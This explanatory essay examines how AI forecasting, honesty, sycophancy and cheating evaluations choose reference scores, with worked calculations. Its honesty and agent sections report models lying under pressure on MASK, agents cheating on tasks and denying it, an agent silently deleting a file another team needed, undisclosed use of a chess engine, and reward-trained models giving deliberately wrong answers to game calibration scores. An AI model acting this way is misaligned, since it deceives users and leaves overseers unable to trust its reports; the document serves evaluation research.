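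A small sample can easily miss a real gap between two forecasters, so a large p-value doesn't show that they are equal. On market questions, Cassi's system had edged ahead of the superforecasters by August, with an index of 76.6 against 75.6. The difference in adjusted Brier score is 0.0047, while the 95% interval for the superforecasters alone runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The evidence that models are ahead is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. FRI thinks models may have an advantage there because looking up data and working out base rates helps on these questions.

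A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI had compared improving models with a 2024 snapshot of people who worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The complaint about the old snapshot is fair, and FRI itself warned that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The complaint about working conditions is only partly right, because the nine days included a group stage. Models' forecasts on ForecastBench are also fixed on the due date, so the lack of updating affects both sides.

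### A price from the same moment

A market price becomes more accurate as news arrives, and it is often close to 0 or 1 just before a question resolves. An evaluator who compares a model's forecast with an earlier price gives the model credit for news that traders hadn't yet seen. Using a later price penalizes the model for missing news that came out after its forecast.

Comparing forecasts made a week apart can exaggerate a forecaster's lead, as the 2026 US Senate race in Kansas shows. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the Democrat, who won, a 55% chance on November 2, the day before the election. Polymarket had 53% that day and 38% a week earlier. The superforecasters' squared error was 0.203, compared with 0.221 for Polymarket's same-day price and 0.384 for its week-old price. Using the week-old price would increase their apparent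 lead from 0.018 to 0.182, ten times as much (author's calculation).

Good Judgment did use same-day prices. Across 16 races, its superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket scored 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. That gives the superforecasters a skill score of 0.15 against the market, but about two fifths of their lead came from Iowa alone (author's calculations). The 16 races are also much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions, because they were decided on the same day and often by the same national mood.

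On ForecastBench, the market price shown to forecasters is ten days older than the one that sets a question's difficulty. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 market questions and found that the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so ten more days of news gave the newer price a skill of 0.09 relative to the older one (author's calculation). FRI uses the newer price because systems on this leaderboard may use tools, and so can look it up.

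### Copying the price

A model that is given an accurate market price can score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the same number. Bastani and colleagues say this tactic works but shows little about the model's abilities. It also means that part of the progress towards parity in October 2025 came from better use of information in the prompt.

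Dominus's remedy is a "copier line", the score a forecaster would get by submitting the shown price unchanged. In August 2026 this was 70.9 on the Brier Index. On market questions, FRI's own basic test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still below the copier line.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus says these entries lost to the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the due-date price, which was slightly harder to beat. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Each was significantly better than the market when tested alone, and Dominus defends testing them alone because other people had singled out both beforehand.

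The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, so their forecasts weren't independent of the market. One wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". But they still seem to have added information beyond the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, found that superforecasters added at least ten times as much information to the price as leading models did. That result rests on a single round of human forecasts from 2024, and the preprint appeared in June 2026, before many of the questions given to the latest systems had resolved.

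Matching superforecasters and beating the market are separate claims. A company that already follows Polymarket gains little from a model that only matches its prices, even if the model compares well with human experts. For a question with no market, the company would care more about how well the model forecasts without a market price.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids both the old human scores and the copied forecasts. It runs regular tournaments in which AI forecasting programs (bots) and ten of its professional forecasters (Pros) answer the same new questions, and it hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using questions that the Pros didn't answer, so the selection doesn't favour bots that were lucky on the shared questions. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two teams.

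A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 therefore means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1 means about 1% less (author's calculation).

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, lists the first four results below. The latest is from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1.

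| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 (author's estimate from the p-value) |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap. The summer result is closer to zero than the spring one, but its interval is wider, so it is no stronger evidence of a tie. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams and 0.784 for the change since spring.

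The result also depends on which bots make up the team. All 274 bots together scored −12.1, about the same as the best ten scored in 2024. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. So a team of the best bots now seems to forecast about as well as a team of professionals on these questions, but a company choosing between one bot and one Pro would probably still do better with the Pro.

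AI has done better in the open Metaculus Cup, where AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people.

### How human references go wrong

A human score can mislead even when everyone involved is competent, most obviously when there are too few people. ConfidenceBench had one human tester, so its human score can't show how much people vary. ForecastBench has many more people, but its parity claim on market questions depends on the 57 questions from the human round that have resolved.

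Comparing one model with a group of people is also unfair to the model, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. For the average forecast, the advantage has an exact size:

Brier score of the average forecast = average of the individual Brier scores − variance of the forecasts

Suppose half of a group gives an event a 60% chance and half gives it 90%, and the event happens. The individual scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. The group's average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625 (author's calculation), which is better because lower, though nobody in the group has become a better forecaster. The median usually brings a similar gain, though it doesn't follow the formula exactly. Combining a single model with other models, as Cassi's system does, could close part of this gap.

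A fair comparison also depends on the time and tools each side had. ForecastBench's public participants had about three minutes per question, including the time to write their reasons, while its superforecasters had nine days. A model that beats the public group has therefore beaten only amateurs working quickly. Models have sometimes had the advantage, particularly in backtests, where they forecast events that have already happened and information about the outcome can leak in through training data or a search engine. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of parity with superforecasters that rely on such tests.

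People who can choose their questions can improve their scores without forecasting any better. Suppose everyone scores 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. Someone who answers 50 of each averages 0.15, but someone who skips half of the hard ones averages (50 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.25)/75 = 0.117 (author's calculation). ForecastBench's superforecasters had some choice like this. If each of the 39 had answered only their 20 assigned questions, the 200 questions would have received 39 × 20/200 = 3.9 forecasts each. The actual figure was eight, so about half of the forecasts were on questions they took on voluntarily (author's calculation). Every question had a median forecast, so the choice affected who forecast each question but not which questions counted. It may still have helped the humans if people volunteered for subjects they knew well.

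Some human baselines include estimated scores for questions that people never answered. Half of the original ForecastBench questions asked about combinations of two events, which people forecast only separately. Karger and colleagues estimated the human scores on these questions by multiplying the probabilities people had given to each event, as if the events were unrelated. This gave the superforecasters 0.076 against 0.130 for the best model, where lower is better. The researchers argue that the method underestimates people, who could have allowed for links between events, so the human lead is probably real.

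*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, would expose most of these problems. It asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the model's. Reporting these details wouldn't make a single volunteer an adequate sample, but readers would know that only one person took part. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible, and give another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

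### Is an overconfident person a fair standard?

People are often overconfident too, so a model could match them and still badly overstate its accuracy. If a person and a model each answer 70% of questions correctly, but the person always reports 90% confidence and the model always reports 85%, the model is less overconfident than the person but still overstates its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

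| | Brier score | Skill against the person | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.250 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Model | 0.2325 | 0.07 | −0.11 |

The model beats the person, and both would do better to say "70%" every time.

The practical argument for accepting the human standard is that someone with a legal question usually has to choose between a model and a lawyer, and neither is perfectly calibrated. If the model overstates its confidence less than the available lawyer does, the client will be better informed by using it. Waiting for a perfectly calibrated model would leave the client with the more overconfident adviser.

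That argument supports a claim about replacing experts, but it doesn't show that the model's confidence is reliable. A client may know from experience that a particular lawyer's "certainly" means "probably", and can ask a second lawyer, who may make different mistakes. One model answers millions of people, and its overconfidence reaches all of them in the same fluent prose. Developers can also correct a model more easily than anyone can correct a profession. In Mariya's medical tests, fitting a single number removed most of the calibration error from two small models.

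A human standard doesn't have to be overconfident, either. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened across 12 domains. Where such a crowd exists, it is a better standard for a model's uncertainty than one confident individual. The same study found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so even a crowd's probabilities need checking against outcomes.

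## What should an honesty score be compared with?

An honesty score should compare what a model says under pressure with what the same model says when it has no reason to deceive. Lying means stating something you believe to be false, so the facts are the wrong reference. Suppose a model believes that a bridge opened in 1931, but the bridge actually opened in 1932. If a user presses the model to say 1932 and it does, it has lied, even though the statement is true. If it still says 1931, it is being honest, because it believes that date, even though the date is wrong.

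A model that avoids every question never lies, so alongside the honesty score, evaluators should also report how often the model said what it believed or did what the user asked.

### "I have no comment"

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an early benchmark, compared models' answers with the facts. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The best model tested, now long obsolete, was truthful on 58% of the questions, and people were truthful on 94%.

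A model that always replied "I have no comment" would count as truthful on every question and beat the human score by six points. The benchmark therefore also scores informativeness, which this model would fail completely.

The skill score is undefined when the reference is a silent model. Such a model is 100% truthful, which is also the perfect score, so the formula divides by zero. With people as the reference, the best model's skill is (58 − 94)/(100 − 94) = −6 (author's calculation). The score is this low because people are only 6 points short of perfect.

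Simple rules could pick many of the right answers in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version without any knowledge of the facts, so a model should have to beat the best of those rules, not just uniform random guessing.

Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that the largest models were generally the least truthful on their test, as they had expected if models learn false answers from human writing. Even larger models have since reversed the trend, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues note in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They argue that such tests mostly measure accuracy, because a model that learns that a popular belief is false will score better without having become more honest.

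### How MASK finds a lie

MASK uses the model's own belief as the reference. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a claim known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

The evaluator determines the model's belief by asking about the claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, the evaluator also asks two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the evaluator records them as the model's belief. If they conflict or are noncommittal, the evaluator records "no belief".

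The model also gets a pressure prompt, which a person has written to give it a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, each of which pushes the model to do one of the following: misstate a well-known fact, misstate a fact given privately in its instructions, stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft containing false claims, or write disinformation.

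A second language model then reads each reply and identifies which version of the claim it asserts. If that version contradicts the tested model's belief, the reply counts as a lie. Vague replies, such as "some people say", count as evasions. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated verdicts in 86.4% of cases. They also removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier replies were lies. Excluding evasions, its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

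The method depends on the neutral answer being sincere. If developers had trained a model to deny some fact in every setting, the model would also deny it under neutral questioning, and MASK would classify the model as honest but holding a false belief.

Another objection is that a model writing a press statement for someone who knows it is false is more like a ghostwriter than a liar. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and don't test each reply for it. In some scenarios the model deceives the user directly, while in others it writes text that would deceive someone else. A low score therefore mixes lying with willingness to help other people lie. Both matter, but a user who only wants to know whether the model will lie to them would need a separate score for the scenarios where it deceives the user.

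### A perfect score for evasion

The MASK honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of examples on which the model lies. Examples where the model evades the question or has no identified belief don't count as lies. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the lie rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, and no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases.

The next table adds three invented strategies. Its last column shows honest statements minus lies, as the net score is right answers minus wrong ones (author's calculations).

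| Model or strategy | Lies | Honesty score | States its belief | Honest statements minus lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 37.0% | At most 37% | At most −26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 46.5% | At most 46% | At most −7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 55.5% | At most 46% | At most 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 73.4% | At most 46% | At most 19.4 |
| Answers yes or no at random | 3% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
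| Always evades | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always states its belief | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The random strategy does well because its answers rarely agree enough to count as a belief that it could contradict. Five coin flips all agree one time in 16, and the reply under pressure then contradicts them half the time, which gives a lie rate of 1/32.

If an honesty score penalizes all evasions, a model that refuses to write disinformation loses points for not stating the truth, even though it behaved well. But an evasion can also mislead. If a company's chatbot changes the subject whenever a customer asks about a safety recall, it hasn't said anything false, but the customer may leave believing there was no recall. MASK deliberately leaves out deception by omission. DeceptionBench counts an evasive reply as deceptive if it serves a deceptive goal, according to *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests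 an automated detector of such failures. The detector often couldn't recognize these replies without knowing the goal.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a lie when a model continues somebody else's text. On MASK's unfinished drafts, one version of the detector raised 13 false alarms, and in 11 of them the model had extended a draft that contained the false claim. The reference judge classified those 11 replies as not committing the model to anything. A stricter judge would have counted them as lies.

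The simplest remedy is to report the shares of honest statements, evasions and lies separately, so that readers can decide how bad an evasion is.

### MASK scores in 2026

Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from one of Anthropic's system cards, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's coding model CWM scored about 45%, similar to most of the models it was compared with, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. These models aren't the latest, and the two sets of results may not be comparable.

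As lie rates fall, the no-pressure reference becomes more important. A model that gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question 95% of the time, whatever the prompt, would give that answer to all five neutral prompts with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, and would give the opposite answer under pressure 5% of the time. Its lie rate on MASK would be 0.774 × 0.05 = 3.9%, although the pressure had no effect (author's calculation). Mythos Preview's 95.4% implies a lie rate of 4.6%, which is not much higher. Real models are probably steadier than this on well-known facts, but an evaluator could check by replacing the pressure prompt with a sixth neutral prompt. The difference between the two lie rates would be the part due to pressure.

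Scores based on different numbers of attempts also aren't comparable. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public implementation of the benchmark, lets the evaluator repeat the pressure prompt and count a lie if any attempt contains one. The default is one attempt. If a model lied in 4.6% of attempts and the attempts were independent, its lie rate with ten attempts would be 1 − 0.954¹⁰ = 38% (author's calculation). The real increase would be smaller, since models tend to lie repeatedly in the same scenarios.

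A high MASK score may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other settings where it could deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) re-ran the public MASK test on 12 models that can process images and compared the scores with how often each model won as the impostor in a social deduction game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model. With only 12 models, the comparison is exploratory. Impostors are also supposed to deceive the other players, so a model could reasonably treat the game differently from misleading a customer.

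### What general ability predicts

A model could also look more honest just because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) tests for this by measuring how closely scores on safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities and training compute across many chat models. Many correlate strongly with both, so developers could present a gain in capability as progress in safety.

An honesty score can also be compared with the score predicted from the model's general ability. An evaluator fits a line that predicts honesty from ability across models, then measures how far a particular model's score is above or below the line. If the correlation between ability and honesty is r, the line's skill score is r², meaning that it removes a fraction r² of the squared error that would result from predicting the average score for every model.

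Ren and colleagues report correlations of this kind for 27 models, using training compute as the measure of scale. These are rank correlations, so their squares (author's calculation) apply to the models' rankings.

| Measure | Correlation with training compute | Share of the variation in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | 0.873 | 76% |
| MASK honesty score | −0.599 | 36% |

Training compute predicts most of the accuracy ranking, and the models trained with more compute tended to score lower on honesty. The honesty result may be partly an artefact, because smaller models gave inconsistent answers more often. MASK records no belief when answers are inconsistent, and without a recorded belief it can't count a response as a lie. The correlation is weaker under other versions of the honesty metric, but still negative. This is good evidence that scale hadn't made these models more honest,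 but weaker evidence that it had made them dishonest.

*Safetywashing* warns that a low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that scored models by coin flips would also have a correlation near zero. An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high, because users would benefit if greater ability led models to lie less. The capability reference is more useful for judging whether a developer's work on honesty achieved anything beyond what general progress would have.

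### People as the reference for flattery

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has no obvious correct level, so researchers often compare models with people. *ELEPHANT* (2025) studies "social sycophancy", the excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. It compares eight models' advice with people's replies to the same requests. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, far more often than people did.

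ELEPHANT also uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. When readers blamed the poster, the models sided with the poster in 42% of cases on average, with a range of 18% to 65% across models. Random guessing would side with the poster in 50% of these cases, and a model that blamed everybody would never do so. Interpreting the 42% therefore also requires knowing how often the models blame posters whom readers cleared.

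A model that agrees with users more than people do isn't necessarily dishonest. Forum readers are strangers with no stake in the poster's feelings, and a friend or counsellor might be gentler without lying. Expressing sympathy isn't making a factual claim, and even a statement that the poster did nothing wrong may match the model's own assessment.

People are an inconsistent reference, too. ELEPHANT found that the preference datasets used to train models, which record which replies people rate more highly, reward sycophantic behaviour. A model trained on these preferences can therefore give replies very different from the ones people write.

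To show dishonesty, the evaluator has to compare the model's answer with the model's own view. One way to find that view is to describe the conflict as one between two strangers and ask who was at fault. If the model blames one of them, but tells that same person they were right when they are the user, it has contradicted itself to please the user.

ELEPHANT's data allow something close to this. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 matched pairs of posts from it, with each pair describing one conflict from both sides. A model that tells whichever side is asking that they weren't at fault may have no stable view of the conflict, or may not be giving it. It may also be judging fairly from the only account it has, which may leave out what the narrator did wrong. The same study found that sycophancy differs between a model's chat interface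 and its API, the route that software uses, so a score from one may not describe the other.

### What does a cheating rate of zero mean?

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, can be dishonest in what they do as well as what they say. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

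The implied reference for an honesty score is an agent that never cheats, and the easiest way to never cheat is to do nothing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. An agent that left the storage full would have scored perfectly on that run.

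The tracker's front page gives each model's cheating rate without a completion rate, so readers can't tell a careful agent from an idle one. Astra probably didn't score well by doing nothing, since it is one of the most capable models available. But capability could still explain some of the ranking, because an agent that can finish a task properly has less reason to cheat. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. It would be fairer to compare models that can honestly complete about the same number of tasks, or to use tasks that no model can complete without cheating.

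*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An agent that did nothing would cheat less than any model that cheated, but it would rank last on honest solve rate because it would solve nothing. The strictest prompt, which threatened automatic failure for cheating, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

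A measured cheating rate of zero is also more reliable when it comes from more runs. Over 125 runs (25 scenarios with five runs each), an agent that cheats 2.4% of the time would have a 5% chance of never being caught. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, and if the 125 runs counted as only 25 independent tests, the 2.4% would rise to 11% (author's calculations). Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because the model it uses to monitor agents may miss some cases.

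In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited none of the available shortcuts, while the worst of the 13 models, from DeepSeek, exploited them 13.9% of the time. The zero rate applies only to the shortcuts the researchers thought to include.

The right comparison for an honesty score also depends on how clearly the rules define cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on its ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra used no engine in the next five games and lost them all. Counting engine use as cheating, the rate fell from 100% to zero. Whether the first 20 games were cheating depends on whether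 a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

Cheating and lying about it need separate scores. An agent that breaks a rule and then says so has cheated but not lied. The evaluator can check the agent's account against a log of what it did, without working out what the model believes about the world. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. A false denial is better evidence of dishonesty than the cheating itself, if the agent still had access to a record of what it had done.

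## Can a skill score reward a dishonest answer?

A skill score can reward dishonesty in two ways. If the reference depends on the same outcomes as the score, a forecaster can sometimes gain by stating a probability it doesn't believe. And a model that chooses its own answers can get a perfect score by giving some answers it knows are wrong. The plain Brier score prevents the first kind of dishonesty but not the second.

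### Why the Brier score is proper

By the algebra in the first section, a model that states q when its answer has probability p of being right can expect a Brier score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A model gets its best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 70%, its expected score is 0.21 when it says 70% and 0.25 when it says 90%.

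Other natural-looking scores can reward a dishonest answer. Jolliffe and Stephenson give one example, the average absolute gap between probability and outcome. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected gap of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30. A smaller gap counts as better, so this score rewards exaggeration.

Language models usually state confidence as a whole percentage, which can't match every probability exactly. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that, under a version of the Brier score, a model does best by always stating the nearest available level, such as 67% for a probability of two thirds. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on this score, its average expected calibration error (ECE) over five sets of questions fell from 0.277 to 0.108.

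### Dividing by a reference

If the reference score is a constant known in advance, such as the 0.1875 in *ConfidenceBench*, dividing by it only rescales the Brier score, and a forecaster still gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. If the reference score depends on the outcomes, the same error lowers the skill score more when the reference score is small. A forecaster can then raise its expected skill score by shifting its reported probabilities toward the outcomes that make the reference score small.

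Suppose a forecaster believes that each of two unrelated events has an 80% chance of happening, and the evaluator uses the pair's own base rate, calculated afterward, as the reference. If both events happen, or neither does, the reference score is zero and the skill score is undefined, so the evaluator discards the pair. In every remaining pair, exactly one event happened and the reference scores 0.25 (author's calculation).

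| Forecast for both events | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, the honest belief | 0.34 | −0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The forecaster does better by saying 50%. Keeping every pair doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator avoids zeros by adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" when calculating each pair's base rate, the best forecast becomes 89%. With 200 such events and a single base rate for all of them, the best forecast is about 80.3%, so the incentive to shade the forecast almost disappears (author's calculations).

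Murphy reached the same conclusion in 1973 after comparing two skill scores based on the Brier score. The score for individual forecasts can encourage a lot of hedging, which means stating something other than one's real belief. The score for a collection of forecasts usually encourages only a little hedging, and is nearly proper for collections of 100 or more.

Hedging can improve a forecaster's expected score when skill is calculated separately for each forecast, even if the reference forecast is fixed. Suppose the evaluator divides each squared error by that of a constant 30% forecast and averages the ratios. The constant forecast's squared error is 0.49 on rainy days and 0.09 on dry ones, so the same error is penalized more than five times as heavily on a dry day. A forecaster who believes there is a 50% chance of rain would get the best expected score by reporting about 16% (author's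 calculation).

Gneiting and Raftery state in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal publication 2007) that skill scores are "generally improper" even when they are based on a proper score. They also reject Mason's 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is an exception.

The incentive to answer dishonestly is negligible when a language model is tested on several hundred questions with one reference. It can matter when an evaluator calculates a separate skill score for each small topic and then averages those scores. It is safer to average the reference scores first and divide once, which is one of the two methods that Hamill and Juras recommend. A model probably wouldn't work out during a test how to raise its score with dishonest answers, but a developer who tunes a model to raise its skill score could accidentally teach it to give them.

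### Wrong on purpose

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes the answer is fixed. A weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains, but a model produces the answer being scored, so it can score well by giving an obviously wrong answer and assigning it almost no chance of being correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with 100% confidence and deliberately answers another 100 incorrectly with 0% confidence. Every squared error is zero, so its Brier score is perfect. Its accuracy is 50%, so a baseline that always states 50% confidence would score 0.25, and the model's skill against that baseline is 1 − 0/0.25 = 1. Its ECE and AUROC are also perfect. Changing the reference doesn't help, because a perfect score has a skill of 1 against any imperfect reference. The model's answers are dishonest, but none of these metrics penalize that because its stated confidences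 are sincere.

A model can improve its expected Brier score, where lower is better, by choosing an answer it thinks is probably wrong and reporting low confidence in it. If its best answer to a multiple-choice question has a 60% chance of being right and it says 60%, it can expect a score of 0.24. If it picks an option with a 2% chance and says 2%, it can expect about 0.02. Brier's original version of the score removes this incentive by summing the squared errors over all the options, so the score no longer depends on which one the model picks. This doesn't work for open questions, which have no list of options.

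A model can learn in training to get a perfect Brier score by giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) describes a model with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, which gives a numerical reward for each answer, and the reward was based only on its Brier score. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00.

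Leaving out refusals would create a similar loophole, which is why *ConfidenceBench* counts them.

### Scoring the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues close the gap by adding a point for a correct answer. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its true confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average.

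Over a whole test, the average reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. The next table compares the saboteur with a model that always tries to answer correctly, is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence (author's calculation).

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill against own accuracy | Accuracy minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half wrong on purpose | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
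| Always tries, always says 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.64 |

For a model that names one answer, this joint score is identical to FutureSim's, so a model that never answers scores zero. On *ConfidenceBench*, it breaks the tie between the two leaders, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.72 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.66. The human tester, who came first in skill against own accuracy, drops to sixth with 0.60 (author's calculations). Gemini moves ahead because the joint score also gives credit for knowing more. These results don't suggest that any model was sabotaging its answers.

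When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the joint reward, it got 62.1% of HotpotQA questions right, nearly the same as the 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. Against a baseline that always gives the model's own accuracy as its confidence, the jointly rewarded model had a skill score of only about 0.11, and the other model scored −0.59 (author's calculations). The joint reward removed most of the overconfidence, but the model still had only a limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

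A reward that combines correctness and calibration can favor deliberately wrong answers if it weights calibration too heavily. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that a proper joint reward avoids this problem if a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one with almost no confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward just meets this condition, since both answers earn zero. If the squared error counts double, the right answer earns −1 and the condition fails. An honest attempt with probability p of being right then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. The model does better on such questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero.

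Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA that is missing some of the necessary passages. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
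| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. But models don't always find the loophole. With the same penalty, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems and hardly changed on another.

Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic score also creates a loophole, because the logarithmic penalty for giving a right answer with low confidence has no limit. When Damani and colleagues tried this on a toy guessing task, the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. They found no sign of deliberate errors when they used the same reward on HotpotQA.

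Even a safe reward may give a model little reason to attempt very hard questions. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that under Damani and colleagues' reward, the lowest-scoring right answer earns no more than the highest-scoring wrong one, which could make training depend too much on the mix of questions. One of its remedies is to cut the weight on the squared error to a third. For an answer with a 5% chance of being right, this raises the expected reward from 0.0025 to 0.034 (author's calculation).

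### Weak references and small ones

An evaluator can also inflate an honest model's skill score by choosing a weak reference. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has a Brier score of 0.09. Its skill is 0.73 against random confidence, 0.64 against always saying 50%, 0.52 against a four-option guesser and 0 against its own accuracy (author's calculations). A developer who picks the reference after seeing the results can choose any of these scores.

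A very strong reference causes a different problem. As the reference score approaches zero, a few answers can change the ratio a lot. Two invented models, each answering 200 questions, illustrate this. One is Model B from the first section, with twice as many questions. The other is right 98% of the time. It gives 100% confidence to 190 answers, all correct, and 60% to the other ten, six of which are correct. The ranges show where 95% of results would fall if the evaluator repeated the test with new questions of the same kind (author's calculation).

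| Accuracy | Reference score | Brier score | Skill | 95% range for skill | 95% range for reference minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
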